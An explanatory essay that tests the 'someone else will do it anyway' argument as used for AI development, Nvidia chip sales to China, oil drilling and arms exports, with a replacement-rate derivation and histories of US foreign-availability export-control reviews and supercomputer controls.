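# "Someone else will do it anyway": how to test the claim when it is used to justify risky AI decisions

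## What the claim says and how to put it in numbers

People use the argument "Someone else will do it anyway" to justify a step that may do harm. They predict that if they hold back, a rival will do much the same thing, so they would lose something without preventing the harm. Governments have long defended arms exports this way, and supporters of oil drilling in the United States have used the same argument. In artificial intelligence, it is used by the companies that build the most capable models, the governments that might restrain those companies and the firms that sell them chips. The prediction is a factual claim, so evidence can count for or against it. Whether a correct prediction would excuse the act is an ethical question.

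An early AI example is an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". They founded OpenAI with others that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record.

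Governments tend to name a country as the "someone else", whereas Altman named a company. In September 2026, two days after the heads of several AI companies had asked the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 14 September 2026). His unstated premise is that China would carry on if the United States slowed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes his refusal to slow down as a matter of competition between the two countries.

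The bluntest version comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use. On the Dwarkesh Podcast of 15 April 2026, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, likened selling such processors to China to exporting enriched uranium. Huang rejected the comparison, saying "it's a chip that they can make themselves".

Officials do not apply the argument evenly. A week after Trump's remark, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop on its own (凤凰网, *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*, 2026, in Chinese). Kratsios and Trump are consistent if other American developers would replace the company that stopped, because the country would then lose nothing. If they would not, Kratsios was recommending, one company at a time, the slowdown that Trump had just refused.

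### Counterfactuals, replacement and being pivotal

A counterfactual is what would have happened if an actor had decided otherwise. If a company released a model in March, the counterfactual is what would have happened in the following months if it had held the model back. The replacement claim is that if one actor refrains from an act, another will do much the same thing. In other words, the counterfactual is much like what really happened. An actor is pivotal when its choice changes the outcome, so an actor is not pivotal if the replacement claim is wholly true of it.

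No one can observe a counterfactual, which causes problems even where the data are good. Oil economists face this whenever someone proposes to close a well. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) give the example of a well in New Mexico that produces one barrel less, after which a producer elsewhere pumps half a barrel more. Analysts can't identify that half barrel in the statistics, so they have to model it. Prest and colleagues also caution about the actor's own counterfactual: the owner of a field that had already become unprofitable would have shut it anyway, so retiring it changes nothing. The same is true of a company that publicly gives up a product it was about to drop.

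"A rival will do it" is easy to mistake for "a rival will do it in our place", but the two differ greatly for anything that comes in quantities. Suppose Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that competes with Nvidia, will make a million AI chips next year whatever Nvidia does. Then someone else will supply China, but every chip Nvidia sells there adds to Huawei's million. Nvidia's restraint would be futile only if Huawei or another maker produced more because Nvidia stayed away. When Patel asked why Huawei would exactly replace the missing chips, Huang pointed to the size of the Chinese chip industry, and elsewhere in the interview to Huawei's record year. We can conclude from those facts that Huawei sells a great deal, but not how much of it Huawei sells because Nvidia is absent. The distinction matters less for things that need to happen only once, such as publishing a dangerous method,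 because a second laboratory's publication adds little to the first.

### Six questions inside one claim

"Much the same thing" covers several predictions about who would do it, how soon, how much of it they would do, how good it would be, what safeguards they would use, and whether they would act regardless of what we do. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Testing the claim requires knowing who "someone else" is. In 2019 the US Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the first Trump administration replied that others would sell if America did not. *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth*, a Defense One article by researchers at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, answers that an advanced system may have only a few producers, or one, and that a buyer's alliances can rule out some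 of those. So even though many countries sell weapons, there may be no second country that would sell a particular weapon to a particular buyer. Altman's email at least named the other party, which makes his claim easier to check.

How soon a rival acts can matter more than whether it acts. Patel granted on the podcast that Chinese developers could eventually train a model like Mythos, an Anthropic system very good at finding security flaws in software. But Anthropic had built one first, so it could hold the model back for a month while American companies used it to patch their own programs. That month is worth having even if "China will have it too" is true. People who use the argument often supply a figure for the delay. In December 2025, Huang put the American lead in models at about six months, according to the CSIS transcript *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on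 AI* (2025). In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put it at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

Huang said in May 2026 that China has "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Patel had put to him estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Both can be right that China has many chips, but they disagree about how harm grows with quantity. Huang thinks the worrying uses need a certain amount of computing power, which China passed long ago, so extra chips change little. Patel thinks there is no such threshold, because more computing power trains a better model and runs more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. On Patel's view,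 if a supplier withdraws and a rival replaces only a tenth of the supply, the withdrawal still has most of its effect.

In the same exchange, Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip has roughly half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200. Huang did not dispute the ratio and replied, "They use twice as many." Using twice as many closes the gap if the ratio is a half, but if it is a third, the buyer needs three times as many. So a claim can be true of the number of chips but false of their computing power. Making up for weaker chips also takes more factories and more electricity, though Huang says China has energy to spare. Officials who apply US export controls have to judge quality and quantity together when they test for foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get a comparable item in sufficient quantity from a source outside the United States.

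The question about safeguards differs from the others because many who make the argument want the answer to be that the rival would be worse. CAAT's *They say*, from a British group that campaigns against the arms trade, reports the government's argument for selling arms to Saudi Arabia, which is that if Britain stopped, less responsible countries would step in and Britain would lose whatever restraint it can impose. CAAT replies that there is no evidence that British sales have restrained Saudi conduct in the Yemen war. If so, ministers could be right that another seller exists but wrong that anything would be lost if it took over. AI developers make a similar argument. According to Business Today's (2026) summary, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models holds that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to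 leave it to less cautious ones.

Anthropic's argument differs from Huang's, though it starts from the same words. Huang argues that selling makes no difference, which requires the replacement to be close on every count. Anthropic argues that taking part makes a good difference, which requires a rival that matches it in timing and capability but is less careful. Altman's email has the same structure as Anthropic's argument, because there would be no point in getting ahead of Google if it did not matter who the developer was. A developer who argues this way is claiming to be pivotal, and should provide evidence that it is more careful than the rival and that the rival is coming.

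The last question is whether the rival's choice is independent of ours. A rival may go ahead whatever we do, but it may also act because we acted, step in because we withdrew, or hold back if we hold back. The Stimson researchers note that arms exporters sometimes restrict sales to a country together, and then one seller's refusal is part of the reason no other seller appears. The company heads who backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 seem to have had something similar in mind. Each of them might be right that a competitor would overtake a company that slowed alone, but that prediction would be false if they all slowed at once.

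### The replacement rate

Economists have worked out the "how much" question most fully, largely for oil. When one supplier withdraws supply, others can respond by supplying more, an effect Prest and colleagues call market leakage. The replacement rate is the share of the withdrawn supply that this response makes up, and a short derivation shows what it depends on.

Let P be the price of the good, D(P) the amount buyers want at that price, S(P) the amount other suppliers offer at that price, and q the amount we supply. The market clears when

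D(P) = S(P) + q

Now we withdraw one unit. At the old price buyers want one unit more than there is, so the price rises, and it goes on rising until the gap has closed. Write S′ for the extra amount other suppliers offer when the price goes up by one step, and D′ for the change in what buyers want. S′ is positive and D′ is negative, since people buy less of a thing that costs more. A price rise of ΔP closes the gap from both sides: other suppliers add S′ΔP, and buyers give up −D′ΔP. Together these have to come to the one missing unit:

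S′ΔP − D′ΔP = 1, and so ΔP = 1/(S′ − D′)

The part that other suppliers make up is S′ΔP, which gives the replacement rate R:

R = S′/(S′ − D′)

Slopes are awkward to compare between markets, because they depend on the units. Elasticities are easier. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent. Let e be the elasticity of the other suppliers' output, d the size of the elasticity of demand (dropping its minus sign), and s the share of the market that the other suppliers already hold. If the whole market is Q units, then S′ equals e × sQ/P and D′ equals −d × Q/P. The factor Q/P cancels, and

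R = es/(es + d)

When the price rises by one per cent, other suppliers add e times s per cent of the market, and buyers give up d per cent of it. The replacement rate is the amount suppliers add divided by the sum of these two amounts. A large s means rivals already supply much of the market. A large e means they can expand output a lot in response to a small price rise. A large d means buyers readily do without or switch to something else. Prest and colleagues reach the same result using the average elasticity of all suppliers, weighted by market share, with a supplier whose output does not respond to price counted as zero.

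Suppose a market buys 100,000 chips a year, 60,000 from us and 40,000 from others, so s is 0.4. Let d be 0.8, and suppose we withdraw 1,000 chips. These numbers are invented to show how much the result depends on e.

| Other suppliers' elasticity (e) | Price rise | Extra chips from others | Chips buyers go without | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 200 | 800 | 20% |
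| 2 | 0.625% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 800 | 200 | 80% |

In every row, other suppliers exist and hold two-fifths of the market. "They can make it themselves" is therefore equally true in the top row, where withdrawing chips cuts total supply by the full amount withdrawn, and in the bottom row, where it cuts supply by only a fifth of that amount. Demand matters as much. If e stays at 0.5 but buyers are so keen that d is only 0.2, the rate rises from 20% to 50%, because buyers bid the price up until rivals find it worthwhile to produce more.

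The replacement rate reaches 100% only if buyers are completely indifferent to price (d = 0) or rivals can supply any amount at the going price (e without limit). Prest and colleagues regard both as implausible for oil, and they criticise people who argue for more American drilling on the assumption of "perfect substitution". They estimate that removing a barrel from the market cuts emissions by about 40 to 50% of what that barrel would have caused over its life cycle. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations, which used different elasticities and replacement oils. If only about half is replaced even for oil, a commodity with many producers around the world, anyone who claims full replacement for a more specialised product should explain why.

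The same study shows how to account for a rival who does more or less harm per unit than we do. If each of our units does harm h and each of the rival's does harm k, withdrawing one of our units changes total harm by −h + kR. For oil, h and k are emissions per barrel. Canadian oil sands cause about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel. Producing one barrel less there cuts total emissions by about 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from a typical mix of fields, but by only about 280 if it comes from other oil sands.

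Applied to the "less responsible seller", the expression shows that withdrawal does more harm than good only if k is above the break-even point, h/R. The rival's unit must be more than 1.25 times as harmful as ours at a replacement rate of 80%, which is easy to imagine, and more than five times as harmful at 20%. A safety-minded developer or a scrupulous arms exporter can therefore be right to stay in the market even when replacement is incomplete, but the lower the rate, the greater the gap in responsibility they have to show. A weaker rival product strengthens the case for withdrawing. If rivals replace 80% of the chips and each of theirs has half the computing power of ours, they have replaced only 40% of the computing power.

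### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the goods as identical, but the products in these disputes seldom are. CAAT quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who says of Saudi Arabia's air force that an operator of American planes cannot just switch to Chinese or Russian missiles. Her colleagues write in Defense One that buyers of American arms have also paid for the training, spare parts and maintenance that go with them. Huang makes a similar point about computing. He explained that a customer cannot change chip brands the way a driver changes cars because "these ecosystems are hard to replace." Shortly afterwards, he called Nvidia's product a chip that the Chinese can make themselves. Patel remarked that Huang seemed to be making two different statements. Both can be true if replacement is hard at first and easier later, but then the claim about self-sufficiency needs a date.

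The formula also works only for small withdrawals, because elasticities describe responses near the current price and a ban can move the price far from there. If we withdraw all 60,000 chips in the invented market, and the elasticities of 0.5 and 0.8 hold throughout, the price roughly doubles and other suppliers replace about 28% of the lost chips, compared with 20% under the small-change formula. The figure rises because the rivals' share of the market grows as they expand. In practice, the figure could easily be lower, since a factory already running day and night cannot make more chips at any price, so its e is zero.

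The last assumption is a competitive market, in which each supplier takes the price as given and produces whatever is profitable at that price. Prest and colleagues think the formula works without this assumption, as long as the curves slope the right way. Dropping it seems safer for oil than for AI chips, which few companies make. The formula has no term for market power or state orders. A large producer facing less competition may raise its price and sell little more, which lowers the replacement rate. A state that wants domestic chips at any cost may order production that no price would justify, which raises the rate.

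### Why the rate changes with time

Prest and colleagues report that short-run elasticities, over a few months or less, tend to be small and are often indistinguishable from zero, because nobody has had time to adjust. Long-run elasticities are larger, often much larger. In the first months after a chip supplier withdraws, for example, rivals can only run existing production lines harder, but after some years they can have built new ones. Different rows of the table can therefore describe the same withdrawal at different dates, with a rate of 20% in the first year and 80% some years later.

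The rate doesn't have to climb that far, because buyers also adapt by finding substitutes or learning to manage with less. If d rises from 0.8 to 3.2 while e rises from 0.5 to 8, the long-run rate is 50%.

The choice between the short-run and long-run rate depends on the harm at issue. For oil, Prest and colleagues use long-run values, partly because storage lets producers and traders shift barrels between years. Patel's case for withholding chips is about "these few critical years", when AI systems become able to carry out serious cyberattacks and defenders need a head start. The short-run rate is the relevant one for that concern, and a reply about what China will eventually be able to manufacture doesn't address it. The long-run rate is relevant to concerns about who will dominate the chip industry in twenty years.

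Some of the long-run response is induced supply, meaning capacity that rivals build because the original supplier withdrew. This is Huang's main complaint about export controls. In December 2025 he said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that with Nvidia shut out, China's semiconductor industry had "doubled, doubled, doubled", against growth of 20 to 30% a year elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies* reports a May 2026 interview in which he said that the controls "left a vacuum", which Chinese companies had filled. Huang wants the Chinese market back, so he has an interest in blaming the controls, and growth that follows a ban is weak evidence that the ban caused it. The right comparison is with the capacity China would have built if Nvidia had kept selling there. Patel suspects that it would have built a good deal, since Chinese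 car and phone makers thrived even though Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years. Huang answers that software ties customers to a chip, while nothing similar ties a driver to a car, so Nvidia's presence would have kept Chinese developers from moving to a domestic alternative.

Induced supply can also push R above 100%. The formula rules this out when supply curves slope upwards, because only a higher price draws in new production. But a chip maker that gains a protected home market may learn to produce more cheaply, and may end up selling more than the original supplier withdrew. In Huang's account of its mobile networks, Huawei was isolated in China with a billion phone users to itself, grew to scale by serving them, and then exported. By that reasoning, a supplier's withdrawal would eventually leave the world with more of the product than before. This claim goes well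 beyond "someone else will do it anyway", and it needs separate evidence that the rival's costs fell, and that they fell because the competitor had left.

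## Official tests of whether another supplier exists

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports of militarily useful commercial products to the Soviet bloc. In 1977 the US Congress told the President to stop controlling any product that the bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required the control. This gave officials the job of checking one kind of replacement claim. *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examined federal agencies for Congress, describes this history.

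The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for the procedure. Its rules, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, are part 768 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply only to controls that the government imposes for national security. If the government also has a foreign policy reason to refuse a sale, it can keep refusing even when other countries sell the same thing.

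### The four criteria

BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the item meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | Definition | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country produces the item or may obtain it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, word from a named company official that the firm legally can and would sell |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | A list of components and their sources, a report that the maker has no financial or administrative link to a US company |
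| Sufficient quantity | The amount would make the control, or the refusal of the licence, ineffective in achieving its purpose | Serial production, foreign stocks, spare factory capacity, an expert estimate of the country's needs |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics that the US control list specifies, and is alike in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life, and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control | A sample, manuals, users' statements, an independent laboratory's comparison |

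For "controlled countries", a list that includes China and Russia, "sufficient quantity" has a narrower meaning. It is the quantity that meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant to its military potential. This differs from the replacement rate, because a foreign maker might replace only a tenth of the missing American supply and still pass if the military needs no more than that, or replace nine-tenths and fail if the military needs more. Huang's remark that China has all the chips it needs is a claim about sufficiency in this sense. The definition works well for a product that a military needs in a fixed quantity, but if Patel is right that computing power has no such threshold, officials would struggle to say what quantity is sufficient.

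The criteria also cover only current supply. A foreign company that hopes to start production in two years doesn't count, although BIS can reopen a finding when conditions change. Officials usually run the test while a control is in force, so the foreign supply they observe includes any supply that the control induced. A positive finding therefore means that the control does little good now, but it doesn't show whether the control was futile from the start.

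### Who can make a claim, and what follows

Any company or person can ask BIS at any time to assess whether it should lift a control. An exporter whose licence application BIS has refused has 90 days to ask for a narrower assessment of that sale. Technical advisory committees, made up of people from industry and government, can certify that an item is available to a controlled country. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a request.

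A claimant has to supply "reasonable evidence", which BIS defines as relevant and credible information. Catalogues, photographs, trade articles and eyewitness statements all count, but BIS warns that one item is seldom enough to meet a criterion. Once BIS thinks foreign availability may exist, it announces an assessment and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information. The Secretary then has four months to decide on an outside claimant's case. The government therefore has to find out whether a claim is true once the claimant has made it plausible.

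If an exporter's application is refused and the Secretary then finds foreign availability, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in that application. A further rule stops exporters from defeating a control through many small sales. Suppose a country needs 500 machines for its weapons factories, and 50 exporters each apply to sell it ten. Each can say that ten machines will make no difference, but together they would supply all 500. BIS states that the procedure is not meant to remove a control in this way, and the Secretary will not approve a sale that would itself defeat the control. The rule addresses a common form of the replacement argument, in which each seller considers only its own small share.

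The President can keep a control in place despite a finding of foreign availability by deciding that lifting it would harm national security. This override lasts six months, during which the US government has to negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the supply. The President can extend the period by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the licence requirement. Nobody can appeal against an override, although a claimant can appeal against a negative finding. The government may therefore be able to change the other seller's conduct, but it has at most 18 months to do so.

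The test's legal standing is now weak. It comes from the Export Administration Act, which expired in August 1994 and whose application the President extended by executive order, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has since replaced it. The government's online text as of June 2026, eCFR's *§ 768.1 Introduction*, still cites sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the old act as the authority for the test. The regulation's list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now American allies in NATO. Part 768 is still in force, but the duty to lift a control came from the old act, so an exporter might have trouble compelling an assessment today. The test may now be most useful as a careful definition of what "someone else will sell it" has to mean, including for AI chips.

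### How the test worked in the 1980s

Commerce set up a foreign availability programme in 1983, and Congress strengthened it in 1985 to reduce the number of products under control. GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987), testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that the number had not fallen and that few American firms had asked for a finding of foreign availability. Company officials told GAO that industry would make little use of the programme until it produced positive findings and Commerce lifted controls as a result.

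By July 1987 Commerce had begun 35 assessments and completed nine. It lifted controls in two cases, on automatic saws for cutting semiconductor wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three more, on floppy disks and two kinds of spectrometer, it decided that the existing rules already required no licence. It rejected the claim in the remaining four, on Winchester disk drives, aerial film, office telephone switching systems and a machine for aligning the masks used in chipmaking. Commerce disputed the totals, saying it had begun 84 assessments and completed 67 by October 1987. Its figures included studies for other purposes, and it did not require a published finding before calling a case complete.

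The record gives no reliable estimate of how often exporters are right, so two successes in nine do not show that the claim is usually false. Defense often disputed positive findings but had never opposed a negative one, so positive findings tended to stall. In all ten unfinished cases that had already been to Defense for comment, Commerce's draft had found foreign availability. Three of these were still unfinished more than two years after Defense replied. Before the end of 1987, Commerce published three more positive findings, on wire bonders, jig grinders and a chemical. GAO did not judge whether any of the findings were correct.

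Checking whether another supplier exists can take much longer than intended. The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months, with a median of 12, although the intended limit was 90 days. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Commerce pointed out that the statute set the 90-day limit only for claims from advisory committees, but GAO said Commerce's own regulations had extended it to companies' claims.

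Gathering evidence was the longest stage, with a median of seven months. The best evidence would have been the foreign maker's sales and component costs, together with the Soviet bloc's military needs. The maker and the Soviet buyer were the most likely to know these things, but neither had any reason to tell the US government, so Commerce had to rely on brochures, trade articles and intelligence reports. It also assumed that a foreign product came from a non-US source unless it saw clear evidence of controlled American components in it. In May 1987 the office had 19 staff and was authorized to have 26.

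Commerce's dispute with the Defense Department caused much of the remaining delay. The law required Commerce to consult Defense but not to obtain its agreement. Commerce denied that it was reluctant to overrule Defense, but the auditors thought its slowness was evidence of reluctance. Neither department fully shared its evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense staff read its files at Commerce's offices but refused to photocopy whole files for them, and Defense said it lacked the staff to read them there. Commerce complained that Defense never volunteered information and turned down specific requests. GAO examined Defense's evidence in two disputed cases and found it "generally inconclusive" because it consisted mostly of what Defense's engineers and consultants knew.

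Defense asked for a presidential override in four cases. In three, on jig grinders, wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers, the President declined and told Commerce to lift the controls. The departments kept arguing afterward about whether foreign supplies existed, and Defense produced new information that it said disproved the finding on wire bonders.

Congress was by then considering a deadline after which an exporter would need no licence if the Commerce Department had not decided. That would have shifted the risk of an undecided case from the exporter to national security, and the Defense Department objected that the deadline could allow strategic exports without a thorough analysis. Anyone who sets up such a test has to choose what happens while the answer is unknown, and that choice mattered a great deal when cases ran for years.

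### The supercomputer case

US law did not require a President to establish foreign availability before relaxing an export control, and in 1995 the Clinton administration relaxed the controls on supercomputers without doing so. It relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The study examined the level of performance above which the government could still control exports. Officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and a good desktop PC of 1998 reached about 400 MTOPS.

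Goodman and colleagues reasoned that controls on computers make sense only if the performance threshold falls within a certain range. The bottom is the level of performance that the government can't keep from spreading. They estimated it from the machines that countries of concern already had and from features that make computers hard to track, such as small size, high sales and many resellers. The top depends on the performance that important military uses require, because a threshold above that level would free the machines that officials want to withhold. If the bottom rises above the top, no useful threshold is left.

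They estimated the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Among the military uses they examined, a group of research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational applications at about 10,000. That left a narrow range, which would soon narrow further if their forecast was right.

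In January 1996 the government let exporters sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in some 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS. Licences granted for supercomputer exports worldwide fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. American companies sent 77 machines to China between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Another 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Senate subcommittee chairman asked the auditors to examine the basis for the 1996 decision.

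GAO's *Export Controls*, published in September 1998, found that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence or analysis for its conclusion that the machines were uncontrollable. The study assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable after two years of open sale, partly because the maker may lose track of machines that customers have replaced. It treated the cost of stopping leaks as intolerable without calculating that cost. Its thresholds were vague, and the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, though the departments had asked for this. Its principal author told GAO that the government had not collected the necessary data.

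The auditors then applied the statutory idea of foreign availability themselves. Only three companies, all Japanese, competed with American makers worldwide. Two said they had sold nothing to the 50 or so countries, and the third gave figures that did not list those countries separately. One German company had made several sales to them, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany both had export controls much like the American ones. India's domestically built machines reached about 2,000 MTOPS and China's about 2,500. China had also announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, which US officials could not confirm. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a machine above 2,000 MTOPS.

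GAO concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to these countries from foreign sources without restrictions. The German sales and the missing Japanese figures mean there may have been some foreign supply, but they don't come close to supporting the idea that foreign makers would have replaced American companies, whose foreign subsidiaries dominated overseas sales.

### Leaks and rival suppliers

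William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, replied for the administration the same day. His reply appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Reinsch said that foreign availability made little sense as a test for computers and that the right question was whether licensing could still keep them from anyone. Thousands of American machines were on sale in Europe and Asia, and his staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered used ones, many above 2,000 MTOPS. Some allies did not enforce American rules on resale.

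This is an argument that American goods will leak, which is different from an argument that foreign companies will supply equivalents. Part 768 separates the two by requiring a non-US source. The difference may not matter to a single exporter. If a Chinese laboratory can buy a used American computer through a dealer in Vienna, an American company may achieve little by refusing to sell it a new one. But the difference matters a great deal to the government, because Washington can track American goods better, punish diversion or let fewer of them out, whereas it needs a foreign government's help to control goods made by that country's companies. Reinsch accepted that control was possible in principle but said it would fail "unless we restrict sales to everybody, including our closest allies". His objection was therefore about the cost of control, which the Stanford study had not calculated.

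The two claims also need different evidence. Someone who predicts leaks should show that goods have been diverted, and how easily. The auditors asked government agencies about diversions and got no evidence that countries of concern had boosted American machines beyond the permitted level. After the best-known diversion, to the Russian laboratory, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts of violating export law and paid $8.5 million. The website offers carry some weight, since BIS accepts advertisements as evidence, but they don't show that a weapons laboratory could buy the machines, install them and keep them running.

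An argument from leaks can also be self-fulfilling, because each time the government lifts a control on the grounds that American machines are everywhere, American companies export more of them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the United States had helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

In 1999 President Clinton raised the limits again, to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones. His report to Congress cited foreign competition, but GAO found that the report implied more than the evidence supported. According to a second study commissioned by the two departments, in 1998, American companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market for mid-range and high-end machines.

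GAO also complained that neither the law nor the President's report defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", which made the new levels impossible to check. It asked Commerce to define the terms, and Commerce answered that they required judgement. Defense said that manufacturers would produce computers with four and eight processors in the millions. But an industry study that both departments had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 machines with four processors and under 200,000 with eight. Customers who wanted to add processors also had to go back to the manufacturer, which gave it a chance to identify them.

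### Where the Stanford study was stronger

One of Reinsch's two better arguments was that the 1995 study was a forecast and should be judged against the market in 1998. By then factories were making millions of chips of about 500 MTOPS and tens of thousands of chips of 1,800 MTOPS. Reinsch showed the senators a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS. The study had plainly been right about the speed of technical progress. It is harder to say whether it had been right about control. Reinsch reported sales of "a few thousand" computers between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, but that figure is consistent with almost any conclusion because the point of no control could lie anywhere from 200 units to several thousand.

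The other argument was about quantity. Reinsch thought the official test was whether China had an industry able to compete with IBM, whereas China might need only four or five machines, or perhaps ten, for much of its weapons work. The point about need is good, but it is a weaker objection to the test than Reinsch supposed, because for a controlled country "sufficient quantity" already means enough for its military needs. If ten machines are enough, a small and expensive domestic production line could meet the test.

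Most importantly, the study described two trends in computer design, and GAO credited it for this in 1998. Makers had begun to build machines that customers could upgrade by adding processor boards, without the maker's help or knowledge, so a buyer could import a computer below the licensing threshold and later raise it above that level. Engineers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. Goodman and colleagues had given clusters little attention and called for more research on them.

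In August 2000 the President raised the export threshold for computers going to countries such as China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already built clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective, because it couldn't stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. The report included a photograph of such a cluster at a research centre in India. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

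In 1998 the auditors faulted the case for relaxing controls, finding no proof that countries of concern could get powerful machines elsewhere. Two years later they found the controls themselves ineffective. These findings are compatible because by 2000 those countries had less need to get the machines elsewhere. They could assemble much of the same computing power from parts that nobody controlled. A search for rival supercomputer makers would have missed this substitute. It still depended in part on the United States, whose companies controlled the processor market and could export most processors freely.

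A cluster was also an imperfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that building one was easier than running it. Without software from a manufacturer, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data between disks and networks by hand. That would count against comparable quality under part 768, because maintainability is one of the characteristics BIS compares. A cluster's total of 70,000 MTOPS therefore overstates the performance a user could get from it. GAO's experts agreed that the MTOPS measure had become outdated, partly because it did not account for clustering.

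In January 2001 the President raised the thresholds again, relying on another forecast, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the change inadequately justified. GAO later reviewed a prediction that computers with 32 processors would become widely available. According to IT World Canada, the auditors found that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from computer makers and their trade associations, and that the prediction "has not materialized". Of the ten companies they surveyed, only Unisys had a 32-processor machine built on Itanium, the chip in question.

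## What arms buyers did when a supplier withdrew

Export officials ask whether a buyer could get an item elsewhere. For weapons, there is also a record of what buyers did after a supplier refused them, because the United States has repeatedly cut off customers over coups, invasions and nuclear programmes. The buyers described here generally found another source, but it often took years, the weapons were sometimes less advanced, and Turkey's replacements came mostly from American allies.

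### What ties a buyer to its supplier

Christian Catrina's book *Arms Transfers and Dependence* (1988) provides a widely used list of reasons why buyers depend on a supplier. The Stimson Center's policy brief *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) groups these reasons under five headings: threat, self-sufficiency, diversification, alternative suppliers, and parts and training.

A country that expects to fight soon depends more on its supplier, because a gap in deliveries could leave its forces unready. It depends less if it can make weapons itself or already buys from several countries. Having more producers to choose from also helps, but the buyer needs the money to pay them, political relations that allow the deal, and forces that can convert to new equipment. It may still need the original supplier for spare parts, training and repairs long after the weapons arrive.

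This last kind of dependence makes switching risky as well as expensive. An air force that orders its next aircraft elsewhere still has to keep its old ones flying, and the original supplier may stop servicing them. Some buyers also pay with grants or loans from the supplier's government, which a new seller may not match.

How much a seller withholds also affects whether the buyer turns to another supplier. The Stimson Center points out that a full embargo can force a buyer to look elsewhere, whereas a narrow suspension seldom justifies the cost of switching. Someone who claims that a rival will fill the gap should therefore specify what the seller would withhold. The claim could be true for an embargo on everything but false for a halt in deliveries of one kind of bomb.

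### Rifles and fighter aircraft

Many countries make small arms, which are fairly simple to produce and perform similarly, so one country's refusal to supply them may achieve nothing. Roy Isbister of Saferworld, an organisation that works to prevent violent conflict, gave British MPs an example, recorded in the International Trade Committee's *Defence sector exports* (2020). Two British brokers applied for licences to arrange a shipment of 30 million bullets from Bosnia to Saudi Arabia. British officials took 14 months to refuse, and by then the bullets had gone. Isbister complained that Britain had never told Bosnia about its concerns. Even for ammunition, then, the sale may have gone ahead partly because nobody asked Bosnia to stop it.

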